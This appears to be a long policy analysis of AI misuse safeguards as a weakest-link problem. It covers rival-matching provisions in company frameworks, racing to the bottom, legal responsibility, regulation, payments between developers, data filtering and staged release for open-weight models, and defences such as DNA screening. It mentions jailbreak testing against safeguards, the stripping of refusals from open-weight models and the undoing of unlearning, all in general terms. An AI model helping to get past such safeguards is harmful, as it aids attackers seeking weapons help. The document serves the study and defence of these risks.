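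The condition in OpenAI's provision may be close to being met in biology. A model counts as High if it gives beginners meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model, is about as capable overall as models for which OpenAI and others strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out such help. If GLM-5.2 or a successor reaches High, OpenAI could argue that the provision applies.

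Even then, the argument would rarely justify removing safeguards completely. If the rival's model gives 8 points of help and A's would give 10 unguarded, A could cut its guard strength to 0.2, but no lower, without helping an attacker who can switch freely between models. The argument also weakens when A releases a better model. If the next one would give 15 points unguarded, a guard strength of 0.2 would let through 12, and A would need to raise it to 0.47 to avoid giving more help than the rival's 8 points.

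### Checking a rival's model

To use such a provision properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own to match would not add to the total risk. Williams and colleagues think all three are hard to judge.

Companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, it hadn't determined whether the model needed them. A company knows less about a rival's model, and may have to rely on published test scores that are incomplete, hard to compare or flattering. It also can't fully see the rival's safeguards. Companies have sometimes tested each other's models, which helps.

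A developer can compare its model with a rival's most reliably when the rival's weights are open, since anyone can download the model, retrain it and test what it can do. This is also the case where relaxing safeguards is most justified. If the rival's model is hosted, the developer would be guessing how much it would help someone misuse it and how strong its safeguards are.

Overestimating how much a rival's model helps attackers is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose developer A's model would give an attacker 10 points of help without safeguards and gives 1 with its current ones. A believes the rival's model gives 8, so it relaxes its safeguards until its own model also gives 8. If the rival's model gives only 3, A's mistake raises the attacker's gain from 3 points to 8. If A instead believes the rival's model gives 3 when it gives 8, A keeps stronger safeguards than it needed,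 but the attacker gains 8 points either way. Because the first mistake puts lives at risk and the second wastes money, a developer should require much stronger evidence for relaxing its safeguards than for keeping them.

In practice, developers are under pressure to overestimate a rival's capability and underestimate its safeguards, because both errors help justify relaxing their own safeguards, which is cheaper. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may be biased about their own safeguards as well as their competitors', and that competition could make this bias worse. The wording of the provisions does little to guard against wishful thinking, because neither OpenAI's "meaningfully" nor Anthropic's "small" is defined numerically.

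The danger also grows with the number of companies deciding whether to relax their safeguards. If one wrongly concludes that it can, the others can cite its weaker safeguards as a reason to relax their own.

### When one company lowers its safeguards

Williams and colleagues describe developers relaxing their safeguards to match a rival's as a race to the bottom. If companies measure themselves against their competitors, the least responsible one sets the standard, and a single company that weakens its safeguards can cause a sudden drop in safeguards across the industry.

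Under the strict weakest-link rule, such a drop does no immediate harm, because attackers were already using the defector's model. But it reduces the benefit of strengthening that model's safeguards later. In the earlier example, three equally capable models, A, B and C, have guard strengths of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.2, and each would give 10 points of help if unguarded. C lets through 8 points. Suppose A and B respond by relaxing to 0.3, which keeps them more protective than C, as OpenAI's provision would require. A year later, customers and regulators persuade C's developer to raise its guard strength to 0.9.

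| What A and B did earlier | Attacker's gain before C improves | Attacker's gain after C improves |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their safeguards | 8 | 1 |
| Relaxed to 0.3 | 8 | 7 |

C's improvement would remove 7 points of risk if A and B had kept their safeguards, but it removes only 1 because they relaxed them. C's managers could then reasonably say that improving is hardly worth the expense, and a regulator would gain less by pressing them. A comparison made on the day A and B relaxed their safeguards would not have included this part of the safeguards' value.

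A and B could try to restore their safeguards as soon as C improved its own. They can change a hosted model quickly, but only if they still have the staff and software. Williams and Freund cite an account by Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's third version, of how much effort the existing protections took to build. Even if A and B could rebuild their safeguards immediately, each company might wait for the others to go first.

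This objection is weaker if C's model is open-weight, because C can't withdraw the copies people already have. A and B would then be keeping their safeguards mainly to protect against attackers who don't switch to C's model, and to have them in place if their own models surpass it.

### Small increases and the choice of baseline

Standards can also slip gradually, as in the earlier example of eight models that each let through one point more than the last. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog in slowly heating water, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep".

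Requiring each company to stay more protective than its rivals wouldn't necessarily prevent an increase in the help available for misuse, because models can also become more capable. Ten successive models could all have a guard strength of 0.9 or slightly better and still each let through more help than the last, if the help they would give without safeguards grew fast enough.

Whether anybody notices depends on the baseline, the situation a company compares its model with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made marginal risk prominent in the debate about open-weight models. Marginal risk is the danger such models add to that from existing technology, including web search. Focusing on it was a sensible response to alarming demonstrations in which a model repeated things anyone could find online.

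Once many capable models exist, Williams and colleagues note, "existing technology" can mean human performance, the company's own previous model, a competitor's model, or the state of the world at an earlier date. For the last of these, they cite Alaga and Chen (2025). Suppose a company's new model will let through 8.5 points of help, while its previous model let through 0.5, the riskiest model of 2023 let through 1, and a competitor's current model lets through 8.

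| Baseline | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.5 |
| Models available in 2023 | 7.5 |
| The company's previous model | 8 |
| The competitor's current model | 0.5 |

All these figures are correct. The comparison with the competitor shows what the release changes for an attacker who can already use the competitor's model, so it helps in deciding about this one release. But the 0.5 alone doesn't show how dangerous the available models have become. The figures for no AI and for 2023 do, because their baselines stay the same when another company releases a more dangerous model.

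Under its framework, OpenAI decides whether a model's biological capability is High by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's later release can't lower that rating. Competitors can still affect OpenAI's safeguards, however, because its safety group considers the risk from other developers' models when judging whether those safeguards are sufficient.

Companies can also compare themselves with safer competitors, which pushes standards up. European transport regulators, for example, apply the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Anthropic's promise to match more effective safeguards has the same effect.

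Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. The comparison is a little unfair to AI companies, since an airline that cuts its maintenance kills additional people, whereas a developer that drops a useless filter may not. But an AI company has a much harder claim to prove than an airline would, because it has to show that practically everyone it stops would get the same help elsewhere.

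### Two unguarded models

Even a company that could prove this might be wrong to rely on it. In the earlier example, two unguarded hosted models, made by developers X and Y, would each give an attacker 10 points of help. The table shows the attacker's gain if one or both models reach a guard strength of 0.9.

| | Y unguarded | Y guarded at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| X unguarded | 10 | 10 |
| X guarded at 0.9 | 10 | 1 |

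Each developer can truthfully say that guarding its model alone would change nothing, although together they could reduce the attacker's gain to 1 point.

Neither company has made a factual mistake, but each treats the other's behaviour as fixed when it results from the same reasoning. Meta's test would, oddly, place both models below the critical threshold however dangerous they were, because a catastrophe that required one of the two models could still occur if either was withheld.

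The value of a safeguard in this example depends on who acts first. The first developer to guard its model does not reduce the attacker's gain, and the second reduces it by 9 points. Giving all the credit to the developer that waited would be strange. Economists have a standard way to divide credit in such cases, the Shapley value, which averages each participant's contribution over every possible order. X and Y each get 4.5 points. With ten identical developers, each would get 0.9 points, even though the attacker's gain would not fall until the tenth acted.

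The Shapley value assumes that everyone eventually takes part. If X is sure that Y never will, X's real contribution is zero, and it might do better to spend its money on respirators. X's decision therefore depends on whether Y's lack of safeguards is permanent. If Y has released an open-weight model, the lack is permanent, at least for the level of help that model gives. If Y runs a hosted model and is hesitating for the same reason as X, X can change the outcome by offering to act together or by going first, because Y could then no longer claim that its own safeguards would achieve nothing.

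Companies have begun to ask for that kind of joint action. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls for "collective action among frontier labs" and government measures so that safety keeps up with capabilities. The proposal is about the pace of development, but the same reasoning applies to filters.

### Responsibility when nobody makes the difference

Suppose an attacker uses developer X's model to make a weapon and kills people with it. X's lawyers could argue that the attacker would otherwise have used rival Y's model, so the victims would have died anyway. Courts often decide whether somebody caused a harm by asking whether it would have happened "but for" that person's conduct. If the lawyers are right, X did not cause the deaths by that test.

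Williams and colleagues compare this to a case in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, none of which protects him. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill even if that owner had protected him, because any two of the other four mines would have exposed him to enough asbestos. If courts applied the but-for test strictly, all five owners would escape liability for an illness they caused together. Courts in some jurisdictions therefore set the test aside when several parties contributed to the harm, and hold each of them liable.

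The comparison works best for an attacker who used several models, since every mine exposed the worker. An attacker who used only X's model got nothing from Y's. Y merely offered an alternative, so it has a better defence than any of the mines. X is more like a shopkeeper who illegally sells someone a gun and then points out that the shop next door would have sold him one too. Most people would not accept that excuse, even if it were true. It is uncertain whether a court would accept it from X, and Williams and colleagues don't attempt a full legal analysis.

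A company that removes safeguards may be in a worse legal position than these examples suggest. Introducing them showed that it knew about the risk, so it can hardly claim later that nobody could have foreseen an attack. OpenAI's provision would add to the evidence by requiring the company to announce publicly that it was relaxing its safeguards. That requirement is still a good one, since outsiders can't challenge a decision they don't know about, but it gives the company another reason never to use the provision.

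The moral argument doesn't depend on what courts decide. If we judge each developer only by the difference it makes alone, nobody is responsible for the 9 points of risk that X and Y could have removed together. It seems more reasonable to expect each to do its part, at least when the cost is modest and the other might follow. A company's duty is weaker when doing its part would be ruinously expensive, or when an equally capable open-weight model has already made the effort futile. The leading developers can afford their filters, and their models are still more capable than open-weight ones.

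## How can the lowest level be raised, and what protects if it cannot?

A company that keeps its filters when others drop theirs has done its share, but attackers can still use the other companies' models. To lower the attackers' chance of success, someone has to strengthen the safeguards on the model that helps them most, make freely available models less useful to them, or add obstacles that work whichever model they use.

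In the earlier example, an attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding on his own and a 10% chance with developer C's model, whose safeguards let through 8 of the 10 percentage points of help it could give. Raising C's guard strength from 0.2 to 0.9 would cut his chance to 3%. If C had trained a less dangerous model, with only 4 points of unguarded help, his chance would be at most 6%, even with no safeguards. An obstacle that stops half of all attempts, such as hard-to-get materials, would cut the 10% to 5%. It would also halve the chance of an attacker who never uses AI.

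### A minimum standard for safeguards

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its July 2026 test results. The standard asks developers to ensure that no known or easily found combination of attack techniques can reliably get practical help from their models with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 such techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks.

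More sophisticated attacks may still succeed against a model that meets this standard, but a model that fails it lacks defences that competitors already use. Timm and colleagues recommend separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring of its reasoning and internal activity, so that one layer can catch what another misses. Several developers use such defences in their products and have described them publicly, so a company that falls short, as Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI did in July, doesn't have to invent its own.

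The standard would raise g, the guard strength of the weakest hosted models. In the example, a minimum of 0.7 for everyone would cut the help C's model gives from 8 points to 3.

A single minimum for guard strength doesn't account for how much a model could help without safeguards, though. To keep residual help at 1 point or less, a model with 10 points of unguarded help needs a guard strength of 0.9, one with 20 points needs 0.95, and one with a single point needs no safeguards. A limit on residual help would match the danger better and spare the makers of weak models from adding unnecessary safeguards. But a regulator would then have to measure unguarded help, which nobody can do well, whereas testing a filter is fairly easy. FAR.AI's choice of a single minimum is therefore sensible for now, as long as the developers of the most capable models don't treat it as their target.

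### What current laws require

FAR.AI can't force anyone to meet its standard. Of the laws now in force, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring safeguards. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and mitigate what the Act calls systemic risks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI; 2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it accept that they will often need "at least the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced. This ties the minimum to the best current practice, so if the leading developers improve their filters, the others have to improve too. The provisions that let a company relax its safeguards to match a weaker rival have the opposite effect.

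Signing the code is optional, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act itself is binding, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. But a recall can't retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

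The European Commission describes the Act's safety duties as relevant to a "small number" of providers. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed between 5 and 15. The Act presumes that the duties cover a model if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A fixed amount of computing is an unreliable sign of danger because training keeps getting more efficient. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cite an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A future model could therefore fall below the Act's computing threshold and still be as dangerous as one covered today.

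California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of their risk assessments, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill. These are developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and they must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

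SB 53's requirement that a company put its framework into practice has some force, but the company largely decides what the framework contains. A developer with weak safeguards could probably comply by describing them accurately. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy brief, predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) found that the law aligns only partly or vaguely with the ten principles used to judge it.

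Disclosure can still raise the lowest level indirectly. A developer might hold back on safeguards partly because it can't see how much effort its competitors are making. Published frameworks and incident reports show some of that effort, and make it easier for customers and investors to put pressure on a company that does little.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also classes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws. Anthropic supported all three state laws, but he thinks transparency is no longer enough. He proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground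 an aircraft.

A rule like that could raise the minimum level of protection among the companies it covers, because they could not sell a poorly guarded model. Anthropic would benefit commercially, since it already pays for strong filters and its competitors would have to do the same, but the public would benefit too. The larger weakness is that an American regulator can't stop a developer abroad from publishing an open-weight model.

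China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to open and closed models alike, but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). A Chinese national standards committee has since issued guidance, which is not law, calling on model providers and open-source communities to agree on rules about prohibited uses and security duties.

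The least-guarded model may therefore come from a developer that none of these rules covers, such as a new lab with little revenue or a company that doesn't sell in Europe. Anonymous volunteers who remove the refusals from an open-weight model and upload the result are even harder to regulate. Under the EU code, anyone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk takes on a provider's duties, but a regulator would have to identify them before it could enforce those duties.

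### Paying for someone else's safeguards

A developer that can't afford good safeguards, or has little to lose from an attack, might adopt them if somebody else paid. Economists have studied this idea as it applies to foreign aid. Under the weakest-link rule, even a purely self-interested rich country can gain by helping a poor one fight an infectious disease, because the rich country's protection depends on the poor country's effort.

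Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007) model such aid in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*. Suppose a rich country has 8 units of money and a poor one has 2, and each would like to spend half of what it has on the shared good. The poor country spends 1, and the rich one has no reason to spend more, because the smaller contribution sets the level of the good. Suppose also that the value of an outcome to each country is what it keeps for itself multiplied by the level of the good. Without aid, the outcome is worth 7 × 1 = 7 to the rich country. It does best by giving away 1.33 units, after which both countries spend 1.67 on the good. The outcome is then worth 5 × 1.67 = 8.3 to the rich country, so it is better off than if it had given nothing.

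The rich country could instead give 1.33 units of the good directly, such as by sending doctors. In this example, the poor country would then cut its own spending on the good from 1 to 0.33, and the result would be the same. *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) compares gifts of money with gifts in kind. In its analysis, money can leave both sides better off when they are equally efficient at producing the good.

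Lei and colleagues compared gifts of money with gifts in kind in an experiment with 140 students in New Zealand, most of them in pairs that stayed together for 30 rounds. Gifts of money raised the shared good more when the two players started with fairly similar amounts (6.25 and 3.75), and gifts in kind raised it more when the starting amounts were far apart (8.25 and 1.75). When the richer players could choose, they preferred to give in kind in both cases, even though this was not always in their interest.

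Giving a laboratory AI safeguards, rather than money to buy them, looks better for two other reasons. A leading developer already has working filters and people who know how to maintain them, so it can probably provide protection more cheaply than a small laboratory can buy it. A laboratory that receives money might also spend some of it on training a more capable model, which would raise h as well as g.

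Clear cases of one AI company giving a competitor its working filters are hard to find, but companies and testers do share information. FAR.AI privately sent the affected developers full transcripts of its successful attacks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have warned other companies about users they had banned. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, they gave its developer something like aid in kind, since a small company might not have paid for such an evaluation. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* counts publishing a safety classifier with a model's weights as good practice, and other developers can also use such a classifier.

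Research on better filters is close to a best-shot good, because one company can find a method and everybody can copy it. The weakest link matters when developers have to put the method to use. Whoever shares a filter can't make the recipient keep it switched on, and the filter does nothing for an open-weight model that people run at home.

### Agreements with side payments

Several developers could also agree on a common level of protection and compensate those that lose by it. In *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, Caparrós and Finus (2020) examine which such agreements would last if any member could leave. In an earlier version, Caparrós and Finus (2016) prove that no agreement that raises the level above the voluntary one is stable without payments. With payments, at least one such agreement is always stable, provided the members initially want different levels.

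In the earlier example on incentives, each unit of common protection is worth 8 to developer A, 5 to B and 1 to C. Left alone, the three developers settle at a protection level of 1, though their joint payoff is highest at a level of 4.7.

We can test whether an agreement at 4.7 would last by comparing each developer's payoff inside it with its payoff if it left while the other two carried on. C would gain 6.7 by leaving, whereas A would lose 6.9 and B would lose 0.1. A and B therefore gain 7.0 in total from staying, which is just enough to give C the 6.7 it needs to stay. The table shows the same calculation for two other sets of benefits.

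| Benefit per unit to A, B and C | Level without agreement | Best joint level | Joint gain | Can the payments hold all three together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.2 | Yes, with 8.2 to spare |
| 8, 5, 1 | 1 | 4.7 | 20.2 | Yes, with 0.3 to spare |
| 8, 8, 1 | 1 | 5.7 | 32.7 | No, 4.1 short |

The agreement is most stable with one keen developer and two reluctant ones, because A then knows that nobody else will pay. With two keen developers, each is tempted to let the other pay. If A leaves the agreement, B and C still find it worthwhile to agree on a level of 4.5, and A gets that protection without paying. Developers can therefore free ride on each other's payments, even though the weakest-link rule stops them from doing so on safeguards.

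The table also fits another of Caparrós and Finus's findings, that the differences that make an agreement stable tend to come with small gains. The AI industry probably resembles the bottom row, with several companies that have a lot to lose and others that have much less. A deal between some of them could still help, as the one between B and C does. A government could also pay, because it represents the people outside the industry who receive most of the benefit.

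Anyone who pays developers to improve their safeguards would have to avoid rewarding bad behaviour, because a developer that expects to be paid has a reason to start with poor safeguards.

### What an open-weight developer can still control

A skilled attacker can strip an open-weight model's safeguards, so its developer has to concentrate on reducing h, the help the model gives without them. One way is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

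A framework that the Chinese company Z.AI and the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI published in November 2026 calls filtering training data one of the most durable defences available. It cites three studies from 2025, including *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. Models trained on filtered data were much harder to retrain for harm than models whose developers had added safeguards after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks.

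Removing knowledge after training has worked much less well. Researchers have broken the leading methods by retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests that those methods hide knowledge instead of deleting it.

Data filtering has limits too. An attacker can give the model the missing documents or connect it to a search tool, and the model may be able to use what it reads. He would still have to find the right documents, which is harder for a beginner than for a specialist. Researchers also don't know exactly which texts produce which abilities. Filtering seems less promising against hacking, because the programming skills an attacker wants are close to those ordinary customers pay for.

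Filtering one model's training data also helps only if attackers have no better alternative, and models already released remain available. Data filtering can therefore slow the growth in how much downloadable models help attackers, but it can't reduce the help already available.

Developers can also release a model in stages. The framework sorts models into three zones. The developer may publish a green-zone model openly if the risk would stay acceptable even with its safeguards removed. A yellow-zone model goes first to vetted researchers, or stays behind a hosted service while evaluation continues. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model.

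Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the model's potential for misuse. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then broadened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This was a clear improvement on GLM-5.2, which it had released two months earlier without a safety framework. But the account comes from a document that Z.AI co-wrote, which leaves out what the partners found and what result would have kept the weights private.

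Staged release by itself doesn't change h, but it gives defenders some time with the model before attackers have it and gives the developer a last chance to stop. Both benefits matter more for open weights than for a hosted model because releasing open weights can't be undone.

The framework recommends judging an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced team could get it to do after retraining. It also recommends setting a lower threshold for dangerous abilities than for a hosted model, partly because one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed. If such sites took these versions down, beginners would have more trouble finding them, though experts could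 still make their own.

All of this is voluntary, so it has the same weakest-link problem. In 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss to test what a malicious user could do with it. Within weeks, according to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

### Openness and the fear of entrenching incumbents

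Strict minimums could end capable open-weight models, which would be a real loss. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model's inner workings and check its developer's claims. Hospitals and governments can run one without sending private data to an outside company, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt one themselves. Open models also give people outside a few rich firms and countries some say in how the technology develops.

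Özcan and colleagues, who support openness under certain conditions, concede that evidence on the economic value of open-weight models is limited. They instead cite a 2024 estimate that open-source software in general will contribute about 2.2% of national income worldwide in the long run.

Minimum standards can also protect large companies from competition. Suppose that testing and documentation cost $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20% for a start-up that takes in $50 million. This concern deserves more weight when the companies asking for regulation already meet the proposed rules.

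SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties. That protects small firms, but a small firm's model may well be the one that helps an attacker most. An exemption based on dangerous capability would be better. A start-up with a harmless model would have no extra duties, while one whose model could help build a weapon would have the same duties as Google. Governments could test small developers' models at public expense, which would remove much of the unfairness to them.

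This wouldn't satisfy everyone, because some models would fail the test and their developers could not publish the weights. The choice between openness and protection is unavoidable for those models, but it can become less stark if society gets better at withstanding attacks. The framework's thresholds account for this, so a model that is too dangerous to release in one society may be safe to release in a better-prepared one.

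### Obstacles that don't depend on the model

Bernardi and colleagues call such preparation adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI without changing which abilities exist or who has them. They divide it into measures that prevent people from attempting harmful uses, measures that make attempts fail, and measures that limit the damage afterwards. They compare it to adapting to climate change rather than cutting emissions.

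Their main argument is that controlling the models themselves gets harder as more people can build them. They cite a 2024 count showing that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 used. With that many developers, some will choose to release models without safeguards, and some governments will let them.

Adaptation can have weak links of its own, as the table shows.

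| Defence | What it changes | Whose effort counts |
|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | The attacker's chance of getting materials | The least careful supplier (weakest-link) |
| Noticing a new outbreak | How soon the response begins | Any place that spots it, so no single country can undo the rest (between summation and best-shot) |
| Inventing a vaccine or treatment | Deaths per attack | The most successful team (best-shot) |
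| Distributing vaccines and respirators | Deaths per attack | Everyone who takes part (roughly summation) |
| Finding flaws in widely used software | The attacker's chance of breaking in | The best finder (roughly best-shot) |
| Installing the repairs | The attacker's chance of breaking in | Each organisation for itself, unless attackers look for the slowest |

DNA screening is the most direct obstacle for someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can check the sequence and the customer before shipping. Özcan and colleagues want stricter screening because AI is making expert knowledge easier to get.

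Attackers can shop around among suppliers as they can among models. Suppose nine suppliers each stop 95% of dangerous orders and a tenth stops only 10%. The average is 86.5%, but an attacker who finds the tenth supplier has only a 10% chance of being stopped. If he would have had a 10% chance of success without any screening, he now has a 9% chance. If the tenth supplier matched the others, he would have a 0.5% chance.

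The lowest level of protection is probably easier to raise among DNA suppliers than among AI developers. A supplier has premises and ships physical goods to an address, so a government can license it, inspect it and shut it down, whereas some AI models can be downloaded by anyone. However, screening DNA orders does nothing against chemical weapons or hacking, and it protects fully only if every country where suppliers operate requires it.

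Outbreak detection is less vulnerable to a single weak contributor. If ten cities each have an independent 20% chance of noticing a new disease in its first week, the chance that at least one does is 89%. Blomquist and colleagues treat monitoring as a weakest-link good, which is right if the aim is to stop a disease at its source. Once it has begun to spread between countries, any one of them can raise the alarm. Similarly, Lei and colleagues class the search for a cure as best-shot and the eradication of a disease as weakest-link.

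These defences also work in layers. If screening stops half of all attackers and early detection halves the deaths from the remaining attacks, expected deaths fall by three-quarters. The combined effect is smaller if, as seems likely, the attackers who get past screening also know how to avoid detection.

Relying on adaptation alone would be expensive, though. On the island Brooks describes, two residents who cooperate need four lengths of dyke, but if one walls off his own half, they build five between them. Similarly, guarding a dozen AI models costs far less than preparing every hospital and power station in the world for misuse of those models.

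### Using the delay

Safeguards on the leading models protect only for a time, but adaptation can make some of that protection permanent. In the earlier example, perfect safeguards on the leader remove a total of 28 percentage points of risk over the seven months before an unguarded model catches up. After that, the attacker's monthly chance of success is 12%. If governments had used the seven months to build a defence that halves that chance, it would remove 6 points every month and exceed the safeguards' total within five months.

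Anthropic tried to use a delay in this way in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because of the model's hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Limited access suits the search for flaws because one organisation can find a flaw in widely used software, and the repair then protects everyone who installs it.

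Many organisations are slow to install repairs, though, so giving a few large companies a more capable model does little for a clinic that hasn't updated its computers in years. Such a programme also leaves out defenders the developer doesn't select. Open-weight models can help them, since anyone can use one to search their own systems for flaws. This is one reason the best policy for hacking may differ from the best policy for biology.

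Toner's case for an "adaptation buffer" depends on people using the time well, and in hacking they have only about four to seven months. A software company can repair a flaw within that period, and a government can buy respirators if factories have them in stock. Amodei writes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulators, and that reforming the process may help defend against biological attacks. Unless regulators can move much faster in an emergency, a delay of a few months won't help much with a vaccine that nobody has begun to develop.
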